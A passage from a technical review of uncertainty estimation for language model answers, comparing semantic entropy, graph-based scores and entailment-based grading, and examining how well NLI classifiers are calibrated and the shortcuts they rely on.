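With Llama, a different baseline that uses no entailment model came within two points of Kernel Language Entropy on four of the five datasets. It prompts the language model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability the model assigns to "true".

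### A ranking of eleven methods

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compares eleven methods, including $U_{EigV}$ and Kernel Language Entropy. McCabe and colleagues invented two of the eleven, but neither of those. They used four question sets and five instruction-tuned models with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters, and measured how well each score, computed from ten answers, predicted whether a separate answer was wrong. They then used the AUROCs to simulate head-to-head contests between the methods, fitted a strength to each method, as in chess ratings, and calculated a 95% interval for its rank.

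| Method | Rank interval |
|---|---|
| $U_{EigV}$ | 1–3 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 1–3 |
| Hybrid count of meanings (McCabe and colleagues) | 1–4 |
| Entropy of the wording, ignoring meaning | 3–4 |
| Hybrid semantic entropy (McCabe and colleagues) | 4–5 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy, from word overlap | 6 |
| Semantic entropy, with token probabilities | 7–11 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 7–11 |
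| Discrete semantic entropy, adjusted for unseen meanings | 7–11 |
| Number of clusters | 7–11 |
| Number of clusters, adjusted for unseen meanings | 7–11 |

Every method that depends on hard clusters alone is in the bottom group. The intervals are probably too narrow, because each pair of methods was compared in 100 simulated contests on each of only 20 real combinations of model and dataset. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are, so a method in ninth place may be only slightly worse than the leader.

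The fourth row shows the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues' result, in which semantic entropy beat entropy without regard to meaning by about ten points. The clusters may be one reason. McCabe and colleagues used a newer but smaller DeBERTa, left the question out of its input, and kept the resulting clusters fixed throughout, so a method that relied on them inherited all their mistakes. The ranking is good evidence that hard clusters from this classifier lose useful information, but weaker evidence against semantic entropy with better clusters.

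### Probabilities, or no clusters?

Most of $U_{EigV}$'s gain over semantic entropy seems to come from dropping the clusters rather than from the extra information in the probabilities. A graph built from labels, or even from shared words, also avoids clusters. Nikitin and colleagues built one version of their graph with DeBERTa's probabilities as weights and another with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the labels. Both beat semantic entropy, but the label-based version was the best overall in their 48 experiments. It also shares the top places with $U_{EigV}$ in the ranking by McCabe and colleagues, where nearest-neighbour entropy finished above semantic entropy using only word overlap. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, word overlap came close to entailment.

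Ties may be part of the explanation. Ten answers can form only 42 combinations of cluster sizes, so discrete semantic entropy has at most 42 possible values and cannot rank the questions that tie at 0. A graph score can still separate those questions. When all ten answers share a cluster, $U_{EigV}$ is 1.05 if the average weight between them is 0.95 and 1.22 if it is 0.80.

The two hybrid methods can help check this idea. One standard correction raises the number of clusters to allow for meanings that the sample missed, and raises it more when many clusters contain a single answer. On its own, this corrected count ranks between 7 and 11. The hybrid count is the larger of the corrected count and $U_{EigV}$, and it ranks between 1 and 4. When all ten answers share a cluster, the corrected count is 1 and $U_{EigV}$ is at least 1, so the hybrid equals $U_{EigV}$. The hybrid also equals $U_{EigV}$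 when all ten answers are in different clusters, because the correction is undefined there. When there are several clusters, $U_{EigV}$ is often below the number of clusters, as in the example with 1.83, and the hybrid then equals the corrected count. So much of the improvement in rank probably comes from sorting questions on which the labels showed complete agreement.

It is less clear what the graph detects on those questions. A lower weight might reflect a real difference in meaning that was too small to change a label. It might also reflect differences in wording, if language models phrase their wrong answers more variably than their right ones, and the good results from word overlap suggest this explanation. An easy test would be to break semantic entropy's ties by word overlap and measure how much of the gap closes.

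### What the average throws away

Averaging the two directions can give the same weight to different kinds of pairs. When one answer adds a date to another, the entailment probability should be 1 from the first to the second and 0 in reverse, which averages to 0.5. The average is also 0.5 when the classifier is unsure and gives a probability of 0.5 in each direction. Kernel Language Entropy has a similar problem, since it gives the same weight to entailment one way and contradiction the other as it does to two neutral labels.

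Da and colleagues treat the two directions of entailment separately. In their graph, the link from one answer to another carries the entailment probability for that order, plus a term for word overlap. Since the matrix is no longer symmetrical, they use a different Laplacian, which divides each link by the total weight of all links leaving the same answer, and then add up the eigenvalues as before. Without the word-overlap term, the one-way pair scores 1.50 and the unsure pair 1.33, whereas averaging the directions gives 1.33 for both.

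The directed score is not necessarily better for detecting disagreement, because the sum of eigenvalues makes poor use of the direction information in the matrix. For example, three answers to a question about when something happened might be "in June 1926", "in 1926" and "in June". The first entails the other two, and all three can be true. If the answers are instead "in 1926", "in 1929" and "in the 1920s", each year entails the decade, but the two years contradict each other. With perfect entailment probabilities, averaging gives both sets a score of 1.83. The directed score is 2.33 for the compatible set and 2.00 for the conflicting one, although a measure of disagreement should score the conflicting set higher.

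Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, use the direction of entailment more deliberately. They form clusters by the strict rule. When one cluster entails another but not the reverse, they pass the probability of the more general cluster to the more specific one. They then rescale the probabilities of the most specific clusters to add up to one, compute the entropy over those clusters alone, and multiply it by one plus the share of pairs of these clusters that contradict each other. In the compatible set, all the probability goes to "in June 1926" and the score is 0. In the conflicting set, the two years each end up with half the probability, which gives an entropy of 0.69, and because they contradict each other, the score doubles to 1.39. Semantic entropy would be 1.10 for both sets if the three answers were equally likely.

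The method relies on labels, so Dong and colleagues checked how consistent the labels were. When the classifier found that A entails B and B entails C, it also found that A entails C 97.0% of the time. Its contradiction labels held when the order was reversed 92.8% of the time. Across four question sets and eight language models, their score had the best average rank. Its largest gain in AUROC over semantic entropy was 7.1%, on questions whose answers tended to imply one another.

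However, passing probability to the most specific answer can hide uncertainty. If a model answers "in the 1920s" nine times and "in 1926" once, "in 1926" is the only most specific answer, so it receives all the probability and the score is 0. Yet the model named a year only once, and its other nine answers fit 1925 just as well as 1926. Semantic entropy would be 0.33, which reflects at least some uncertainty.

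## Whether the entailment probabilities are calibrated

A graph score such as $U_{EigV}$ treats the gap between entailment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 as a real difference between two pairs of answers. That is reasonable only if the probabilities are calibrated, and a good AUROC doesn't show that they are.

### What an entailment probability of 0.8 should mean

If a calibrated entailment model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.8 for each of a thousand pairs of answers, the premise entails the hypothesis in about 800 of them. One pair can't show whether 0.8 was right, because the hypothesis either follows or it doesn't. Calibration is therefore measured over a collection of pairs, and a model can be calibrated on one collection but not on another.

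The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the pairs into bins by the probability of the top label, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of its labels that were correct:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of pairs, $B_m$ is the set of pairs in bin m, acc is the share of those pairs with a correct top label, and conf is their average top-label probability. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs fall in one bin, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 40 fall in another, with an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09, so confidence differs from accuracy by nine percentage points on average.

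A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. On a dataset split evenly among the three labels, a classifier that gave each label a probability of one third for every pair would have an ECE of about 0, but it wouldn't separate entailment from neutral or contradiction.

ECE is also computed from the probability of the model's top label, while a graph of answers uses the probability of entailment. If the model gives 0.90 to neutral and 0.05 to entailment, ECE uses the 0.90 and the graph uses the 0.05. A more relevant test would bin the pairs by entailment probability and compare the probabilities in each bin with the fraction of pairs that are entailments.

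Even perfectly calibrated entailment probabilities would not give the chance that two answers mean the same thing. If the probability is 0.8 in each direction, the chance that both entailments hold could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, depending on how often both fail. The average that Lin and colleagues use as a weight would be 0.8, the top of that range.

### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all three scores by one number T before the softmax:

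$$P_T(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. We choose T by minimising $-\sum_n \log P_T(y_n)$ over a set of labelled pairs, where $y_n$ is the correct label of pair n. This loss heavily penalises very low probabilities for correct labels.

If a pair of answers scores 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, the exponentials of the scores are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, so the entailment probability is 0.94. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, so the entailment probability falls to 0.74.

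Entailment is still the top label, and would be at any temperature, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Clusters formed from the top labels therefore stay the same, so the entailment model's calibration makes no difference to a program that uses only those labels. Many programs still work this way. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), for example, runs Microsoft's MNLI classifier in both directions and uses only the predicted labels. But a program that required an entailment probability of at least 0.8 would accept the pair above before scaling and reject it afterwards.

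Changing the temperature can change graph scores. In the earlier example with three answers, lowering $w_{AB}$ from 0.9 to 0.6 raises $U_{EigV}$ from about 1.83 to 2.01. But a high temperature pulls all probabilities towards one third, so it would also raise the weights of the two weak links. If those weights rose from 0.1 to 0.2 at the same time, the score would return to about 1.83. The net effect depends on each question's mix of strong and weak links, so a new temperature can change the ranking of questions and therefore the AUROC.

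### Tests on NLI datasets

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older relatives of DeBERTa. They trained each model on one dataset and measured ECE on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from another source. For NLI, they trained on SNLI, the dataset of photo captions, and used MNLI as the other source. For paraphrase detection, they trained on pairs of Quora questions and used pairs of tweets as the other source. The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

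| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI | SNLI | 90.0% | 2.54 | 1.14 |
| BERT | SNLI | MNLI | 73.5% | 7.03 | 3.61 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | SNLI | 91.2% | 1.93 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | MNLI | 78.8% | 3.62 | 1.46 |
| RoBERTa | Quora | Quora | 91.1% | 2.33 | 0.88 |
| RoBERTa | Quora | Twitter | 86.7% | 9.55 | 7.86 |

The probabilities were well calibrated on familiar pairs and less so on unfamiliar ones. Temperature scaling fitted on SNLI worked well on MNLI, but scaling fitted on Quora barely helped on Twitter, probably because the temperature was far too low. RoBERTa's best temperature was 1.16 on SNLI and 1.25 on MNLI, but 1.39 on Quora and 2.79 on Twitter.

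Paraphrase detection is closer than ordinary NLI to matching answers, so the Twitter result is a warning. But it may overstate the problem, because the Twitter dataset counts two tweets as paraphrases if they share a link, and tweets that link to the same page can say different things.

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) ran a larger comparison in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, which included DeBERTa in two sizes. They trained five types of model on MNLI and tested them on SNLI, the reverse of Desai and Durrett's arrangement. All five were worse calibrated on SNLI than on MNLI. The larger versions were slightly worse calibrated than the smaller ones on MNLI but better on SNLI, which favours DeBERTa-large over a smaller substitute. Of the four corrections they tried, temperature scaling reduced ECE the most.

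SNLI and MNLI are fairly similar, since crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in both under similar instructions. A question followed by a two-word answer differs more from both, and we can't tell from these results how much larger the error would be on such inputs.

### Pairs of language model answers

Nobody seems to have published a calibration test of an entailment model on pairs of language model answers. Kuhn and colleagues, Lamb and colleagues, and Chejarla came closest with audits in which they counted correct judgements, but they didn't compare the counts with the model's probabilities. A calibrated model with an average confidence of 0.94 would be right about 94% of the time, but so could an overconfident model with an average confidence of 0.99.

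Answers to an easy question mostly agree, whereas MNLI's pairs are split evenly among the labels, so a model trained on MNLI will probably be miscalibrated on these answers. If the pairs with each label otherwise looked the same as in training, we could correct the probabilities by multiplying each one by its label's new frequency divided by its old one, then rescaling them to sum to one.

Suppose that 80% of answer pairs are entailments and that the other two labels have 10% each. The multipliers are 0.8 ÷ 0.333 = 2.4 for entailment and 0.1 ÷ 0.333 = 0.3 for each of the others. If the model gives a pair probabilities of 0.5 for entailment, 0.4 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction, multiplying gives 1.2, 0.12 and 0.03. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a corrected entailment probability of 0.89. The correction can also change the label from neutral to entailment. If the model had given 0.4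 to entailment and 0.5 to neutral, the corrected entailment probability would be 0.84.

This error makes the model underconfident about agreement, whereas people usually worry that neural networks are overconfident. It would also produce wrong splits like those Lamb and colleagues found among refusals, though differences in wording could explain those splits equally well.

The frequencies also vary between questions. On a hard question, a language model's answers may differ so much that few pairs match, and the multipliers above would then be badly wrong. An entailment model could be calibrated over a whole dataset yet underestimate the probability of agreement on easy questions and overestimate it on hard ones. This would shrink the difference between easy and hard questions that an uncertainty score should detect.

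### When people disagree about the label

ECE needs a correct label for each pair, and people often can't agree on one. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built a dataset called ChaosNLI by collecting 100 labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MNLI pairs. They picked pairs on which only three of the five original labels agreed, so disagreement is far more common in ChaosNLI than in NLI data generally. Carelessness explains little of the disagreement, because they also gave annotators easy pairs and blocked anyone who did badly on them.

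In one pair, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. For other pairs, a clear majority chose a different label than before. For example, three of the original five annotators thought that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

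Pairs with unanimous original labels can divide people too. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) included 12 such pairs to catch inattentive annotators, but the new annotators disagreed about them and gave legitimate reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) gives an example in which a museum displays some original wax models, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. All the original labels were neutral, but the new ones were 73% neutral, 23% entailment and 4% contradiction. One person who chose entailment reasoned that museums generally attract many visitors.

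An entailment probability of 0.8 can therefore mean an 80% chance that the pair's one true label, taken to be the majority vote, is "entailment", or it can mean that 80% of people would say the premise entails the hypothesis. Under the second reading, the ideal value for the parachute pair is 0.5, and a model that gave 0.99 would be wrong whichever label had narrowly won the vote.

*Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019) proposes predicting a person's estimate of how probable the hypothesis is, given the premise. This estimate can differ sharply from the share of people who say "entails". For example, everyone might agree that a hypothesis is 90% likely but doesn't strictly follow from the premise.

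### A perfect model with a poor calibration score

The two readings call for different tests. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an imaginary classifier that gives each label a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, its ECE is 0.25, because the majority label received 75% of the votes on average. An ordinary RoBERTa model had a lower ECE of 0.14, so by this measure it was better calibrated than a classifier that reproduced human opinion exactly.

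Baan and colleagues proposed measuring, for each pair, the distance between the model's probabilities and the shares of people who chose each label. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over the three labels. If people split 50/50 between entailment and neutral and the model gives 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. This was close to a best case, because they chose the temperature of 2.0 on the test pairs. Scaling reduced the number of pairs with very large distances, but also the number with distances near zero.

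Nie and colleagues compared nine models trained on SNLI and MNLI with the share of people who chose each label on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. All nine were further from the human shares than a uniform guess of one third per label. On their scale, RoBERTa-large had a distance of 0.311, compared with 0.302 for the uniform guess and 0.070 for a fresh group of 100 people. People disagree unusually often about these pairs, so a uniform guess comes closer to the human shares here than it would on ordinary data.

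The training labels may be part of the cause. Training on labels from randomly chosen readers would tend to push the model's probability for each label toward the share of readers who choose it, because those shares are the best prediction of a random reader's label. But most MNLI training labels come from the people who wrote the hypotheses and knew what they meant, so the labels probably leave out much of the disagreement that readers would show.

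Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this with a newer, small DeBERTa model already trained on several NLI datasets. Kohli trained it further on 2,179 ChaosNLI pairs, using as the target either the majority label or the share of annotators who chose each label, and tested it on 467 other pairs.

| Training target | Accuracy | ECE against the majority label | Calibration error against human shares | Correlation with human disagreement |
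|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.49 |
| Human shares | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.64 |

Each version was well calibrated by one standard and about three times worse by the other, so any claim that DeBERTa is or isn't calibrated needs to specify the target. The last column compares the entropy of the model's probabilities with the entropy of the human labels, which shows how well the model could tell contentious pairs from clear ones. Training on the shares improved this considerably.

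For comparing answers, the share of people who judge that one answer entails the other seems a more useful target than the majority label. Whether two answers agree depends partly on how readers interpret them, especially when the answers are ambiguous. Someone who needs a firm decision about each pair may still prefer the majority label.

### Predicting how four people will disagree

A person can also find two labels acceptable for the same pair, which a softmax can't represent because its three probabilities must add up to one. In the VariErrNLI dataset, four annotators chose one or more labels for each of 500 MNLI pairs and explained each choice. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) used this dataset in a public contest, where systems had to predict the share of annotators who would accept each label. In one pair, someone says "yeah i can believe that",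 and the hypothesis is "I agree with what you said." Two annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral.

The score measured the distance between the predicted and true shares, so 0 was perfect. Always predicting the most frequent pattern scored 0.595. The best system, a fine-tuned BERT model, scored 0.233, but it used information about the individual annotators and their explanations. All four annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the score reflects what the model learned about them as well as how well it judges entailment.

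*Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) scored 0.31, a statistical tie for first place, with a new use of semantic entropy. The method has a language model generate explanations for each possible label, groups the explanations by meaning with an entailment model, and uses the resulting entropies to help predict how people would split among the labels. An entailment model can therefore help estimate disagreement about entailment, although its own probabilities capture that disagreement poorly.

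Three systems built on large language models scored between 0.356 and 0.449, clearly beating the simple baseline, so language models can predict some of the disagreement. But at least two of the systems had examples of each annotator's earlier labels, which someone prompting a language model to judge two answers would not normally have. The contest is therefore weak evidence about the calibration of such judges. A judge that replies only "yes" or "no" gives no probability to test unless its user reads the token probabilities or asks it many times. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also compares a model's probabilities with the share of people who chose each label, but it uses ChaosNLI, which again contains no language model answers.

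### The judge and the answering model

Work on semantic entropy also uses "calibration" to describe the model that answers the questions. If seven of that model's ten answers fall in one cluster, its confidence in that meaning is 0.7, and it is calibrated if answers given with that confidence are correct 70% of the time. When the entailment model outputs 0.7, that is its probability that one text follows from another, so either model can be calibrated without the other.

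Lamb and colleagues measured the answering model's calibration using a close variant of ECE. With a Qwen model on Natural Questions, confidence based on the share of answers in a cluster was off by an average of 0.487 at a temperature of 1 and 0.319 at 0.5. Fitting the temperature to data reduced the error to 0.155. On SQuAD, where the model had a passage to read, the error was only 0.051 before any adjustment.

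The temperature here is the sampling temperature, which changes the answers themselves, whereas a temperature applied to the entailment model changes only the strength of the links between them.

The entailment model's errors can still distort such measurements. If it wrongly separates one of ten equivalent answers from the rest, the answering model's apparent confidence falls from 1.0 to 0.9. If those answers are wrong, this makes the answering model look less overconfident than it is.

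### Recalibrating on a few hundred pairs

Someone who wants to use entailment probabilities can recalibrate the model on pairs of answers from the system they plan to monitor. The pairs should come from many questions, because pairs from the same question share the same facts and much of the same wording. Ten answers to one question form 90 ordered pairs, but 90 pairs from each of four questions would be far less informative than one pair from each of 360 questions. The inputs should have the same format as in monitoring, including whether they contain the question.

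Several people should then label each pair, and the user has to decide whether the target is the majority label or the share of votes. With shares $h_{nk}$ for each pair n and label k, the temperature should minimise

$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} h_{nk}\,\log P_T(k \mid n)$$

which becomes the earlier formula when everyone agrees. Fitting one number takes little data. Kohli used 467 pairs, and those for the majority-label model led to a temperature of about 1.05, hardly a change at all. If the answer pairs have very different label frequencies from MNLI, it would make sense to fit a constant for each label's score as well. Unlike a temperature, these constants can change the top label.

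Checking a model's calibration takes more data than adjusting it. Suppose 300 separate test pairs fall evenly into ten bins, with an accuracy of about 80% in each. With 30 pairs per bin, the observed accuracy will typically differ from the true accuracy by about six percentage points by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of around 0.06. A measured ECE of 0.05 would not be evidence of a problem, nor would a drop from 0.07 to 0.05 be evidence of an improvement.

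A temperature can't correct a wrong label, so "kiwano" and "kiwi", which the small DeBERTa in Chejarla's experiment merged, would stay in one cluster.

A single temperature also cannot identify the pairs that people would disagree about, because it is the same for every pair. In Kohli's experiment, temperature scaling raised the majority-label model's correlation with human disagreement only from 0.487 to 0.491, while the model trained on human shares reached 0.643. That model was trained on 100 labels per pair, but far fewer gave much of the improvement. Ten labels per pair gave 91% of the improvement in matching the human shares and 74% of the improvement in identifying contentious pairs. Three labels gave 81% and 51%, respectively.

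Even a small set of pairs with human shares can help. In *Distributed NLI* (2021), using 100 such pairs instead of none reduced one measure of distance from the human shares on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI from 0.370 to 0.187, and another from 0.235 to 0.202. Those pairs came from the same source as the test data, just as a user's own answer pairs would come from the same source as the answers being judged.

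Recalibration can also produce probabilities that are accurate on average but not very informative. *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing* (2020) describes question-answering systems whose confidence estimates were too high on unfamiliar data. Recalibrating on some of that data largely fixed the problem, but the new estimates separated right answers from wrong ones much less sharply than estimates developed on that data from the start. If the same happened with an entailment model, most pairs might get middling probabilities, and graphs built from them would differ little between questions.

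The fitted temperature also applies only to the kind of pairs it was fitted on. A new language model, a prompt that allows longer answers or a harder set of questions could each require a different temperature, as moving from Quora to Twitter did for RoBERTa. The user would need new labels to find out.

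## Including the question and grading against a reference answer

To measure an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers were right. Kuhn and colleagues compared the wording of each answer with the reference answer, the one the dataset gives as correct. That is a reasonable check on answers of a few words, but it fails on the longer answers that newer models tend to write. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, used an entailment model for this check instead.

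One example comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and the reference answer is "yes". Mistral-7B, a small open model, replied that Derrickson is an American director, Wood was an American filmmaker, and both have the same nationality. This is correct but doesn't contain the word "yes", so comparing the strings would mark it wrong.

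### Why grading needs only one direction

Balamurali and Cheng use the model's answer as the premise and the reference as the hypothesis, and run the classifier once. If the reference is "in 1926", the answer "in June 1926" entails it and passes, while "in the 1920s" doesn't and fails. This asymmetry suits grading, because an answer may add detail to the reference but shouldn't be vaguer than it.

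When a program compares two sampled answers, neither is the reference answer. If it checked only whether the first entails the second, "in 1926" followed by "in the 1920s" would match, but the same answers in reverse order would not. Strict bidirectional entailment requires each answer to entail the other, so their order doesn't affect the result.

The one-way check doesn't test the answer's other claims. An answer that names Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species* but wrongly dates the book to 1869 still entails "Charles Darwin", so it passes. That is fine for grading the question about the author, but a passing grade doesn't mean that everything in the answer is true.

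### From an entailment probability to a grade

The premise consists of the word "question:", the question, the word "answer:" and the model's answer. The hypothesis repeats the question and gives the reference answer after the words "ground truth:". For the capital of France, the hypothesis would be "question: What is the capital of France? ground truth: Paris". The classifier is a large DeBERTa-v3 model whose training data included 885,242 NLI pairs from MNLI and several later collections. The score is the classifier's entailment probability, and an answer that scores above 0.5 counts as correct.

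Balamurali and Cheng found that the classifier sometimes missed a reference buried in a long answer. They therefore added a flag, m, which is 1 if the reference appears word for word in the answer and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression combines the flag with the entailment probability, s:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + w_1 s + w_2 m$$

The published formula lacks the constant b. Without it, positive weights would make z positive for every answer, so P(correct) would always exceed 0.5 and the program would mark every answer correct. The paper's actual program must have had a constant, which standard software adds by default.

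The flag lowers the entailment probability that an answer needs to pass. Suppose b = −2, w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1.2. An answer that doesn't contain the reference passes if s is above 0.5, and an answer that contains it passes if s is above 0.2. This helps an answer that states the reference in the middle of a long explanation. It also helps a wrong answer that mentions the reference, such as "Rome, not Paris" when the reference is "Paris". If the flag is a plain substring test, the reference "no" would also match the word "known".

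They fitted the weights on 5,000 other HotpotQA questions and argued that the choice of dataset hardly matters, because the regression's only inputs are s and m. That is partly right, but the best weights also depend on how many answers are correct and how often a wrong answer contains the reference, and both can vary between datasets.

### Results on 3,000 answers

To test the method, Balamurali and Cheng built a dataset called DIVER-QA. It has 120 questions from each of five sources: HotpotQA, TriviaQA, SQuAD, AdversarialQA (questions designed to be difficult for models) and MedQA (questions from medical exams). They took the first questions that gave a suitable mix of topics, rather than drawing them at random. Five language models, from the small Phi-3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each answered all 600 questions, which gave 3,000 answers.

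Three people judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the majority decided. There were five judges in all, three graduate students in computer science and two high-school students, and each covered three of the five sources. For any one model and source, two judges usually agreed on more than 95% of the answers, and never on fewer than 88%.

The table compares several automatic graders with these human verdicts. BEM is a small classifier trained to judge whether two answers to a question are equivalent. BERTScore measures the similarity between the word vectors of two texts. The last two columns are not in the paper, but they can be calculated from its published scores to within one or two answers.

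| Grader | Accuracy | Correlation with human verdicts | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI with the flag | 84.5% | 0.660 | 370 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 0.641 | 387 | 105 |
| NLI alone | 83.6% | 0.654 | 416 | 77 |
| BEM | 82.3% | 0.555 | 273 | 258 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2% | 0.004 | 801 | 512 |
| BERTScore | 48.8% | 0.245 | 1,467 | 70 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 28.5% | 0.073 | 2,144 | 0 |
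| Marking every answer correct | 72.9% | – | 0 | 814 |

The correlation is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to the human ones:

$$MCC = \frac{A_g R_b - R_g A_b}{\sqrt{G\,B\,A\,R}}$$

G and B are the numbers of good and bad answers, and A and R are the numbers the grader accepted and rejected. A subscript limits a count to good or bad answers, so $A_g$ is the number of good answers accepted. For NLI alone, the numerator is 1,770 × 737 − 416 × 77, the product under the root is 2,186 × 814 × 1,847 × 1,153, and the result is 0.654.

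The human judges accepted 72.9% of the answers, so a grader that marked every answer correct would reach that accuracy. This makes accuracies near 84% less impressive than they look. The correlations are more informative, and by that measure the two NLI methods perform about as well as GPT-4o and much better than BEM.

The scores of NLI alone and GPT-4o differ by one answer in 3,000. With the flag, NLI gets 27 more answers right than GPT-4o, but this could easily be chance, especially since the five answers to each question share a reference. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also had to reply with only a 0 or 1, a restriction that Balamurali and Cheng blame for the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B.

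The version with the flag rejected 46 fewer good answers than NLI alone and accepted 18 more bad ones. The flag may not account for all of the improvement, because the regression also resets the cut-off for answers that don't contain the reference.

The abstract of *Revisiting NLI* gives an accuracy of 89.9%, which matches no figure in the results table. With the flag, the accuracies for each answering model range from 82.7% to 86.5%, so their average can't be 89.9% either. The table is more believable because its accuracies, F1 scores and correlations are all consistent with the same counts.

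The better graders were right about more than 90% of the SQuAD answers, but only 65% to 74% of the MedQA answers. Medical vocabulary may be one reason. The input format may be another, because exam questions often describe a patient at length and the template includes the description twice. Two texts with different diagnoses would then be identical except for a few words.

Balamurali and Cheng also say that the method misses partly correct answers and answers with several steps. DIVER-QA can't measure the first problem because its judges could choose only "yes" or "no". DIVER-QA also contains no mathematical reasoning.

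### What the question adds

A grader can hardly judge an answer without the question when the reference is just "yes". Comparing two sampled answers can also require the question. For example, "Bob" and "the second one" mean the same thing as answers to "Who is older, Ann or Bob?", but a reader who hasn't seen the question couldn't tell.

Balamurali and Cheng offer some evidence that including the question helps. In DIVER-QA, the four best graders all received the question, while BERTScore, word overlap and two similar measures compared only the answer with the reference. Balamurali and Cheng call this difference a critical factor in the performance gap between the two groups.

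But the two groups differ in other ways. The successful graders judge whether one answer implies or matches another, while the unsuccessful ones measure similarity, which is bound to be low between a paragraph and a single word. The cut-off of 0.5 also suited some methods better than others. BERTScore wrongly rejected 1,467 good answers and wrongly accepted only 70 bad ones, so a lower cut-off would probably have improved its accuracy a lot. Llama-3.1-8B also received the question if its prompt was the same as GPT-4o's, yet its verdicts were almost unrelated to the human ones.

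*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* describes clustering answers with and without the question but reports results only without it, so the decision to leave the question out is weak evidence against including it. In the experiments on detecting wrong answers, the prompt asked for a brief but complete sentence, and "The capital of France is Paris" is easier to understand without the question than "Paris" is.

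### Shared words and false entailments

Putting the question on both sides also gives the premise and hypothesis many words in common, and NLI classifiers have a history of treating shared words as a sign of entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS around three shortcuts that a classifier might learn:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any sentence made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then entail "The doctor paid the actor".
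- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete clause inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

The training data encourage these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MNLI training pairs that fit the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a classifier could label them correctly with another shortcut, treating such a negation as a sign of contradiction.

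HANS has 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs generated from templates, and half of them are entailments. McCoy and colleagues tested four classifiers trained on MNLI, including BERT. The classifiers labelled nearly all the entailments correctly but mostly scored below 10% on the other pairs, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got 84% on ordinary MNLI pairs, yet it wrongly predicted entailment whenever the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. People recruited online averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so the difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain why the classifiers did so much worse on the non-entailed pairs.

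Adding 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data largely fixed BERT's errors on HANS. The improvement didn't always extend to sentence types left out of the extra data, so BERT had learned some of the exceptions but still partly relied on the shortcuts.

More recent tests still find the problem, to varying degrees. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and ran them on the HANS pairs without entailment:

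| Shortcut | BERT, accuracy | RoBERTa, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5% | 80.5% |
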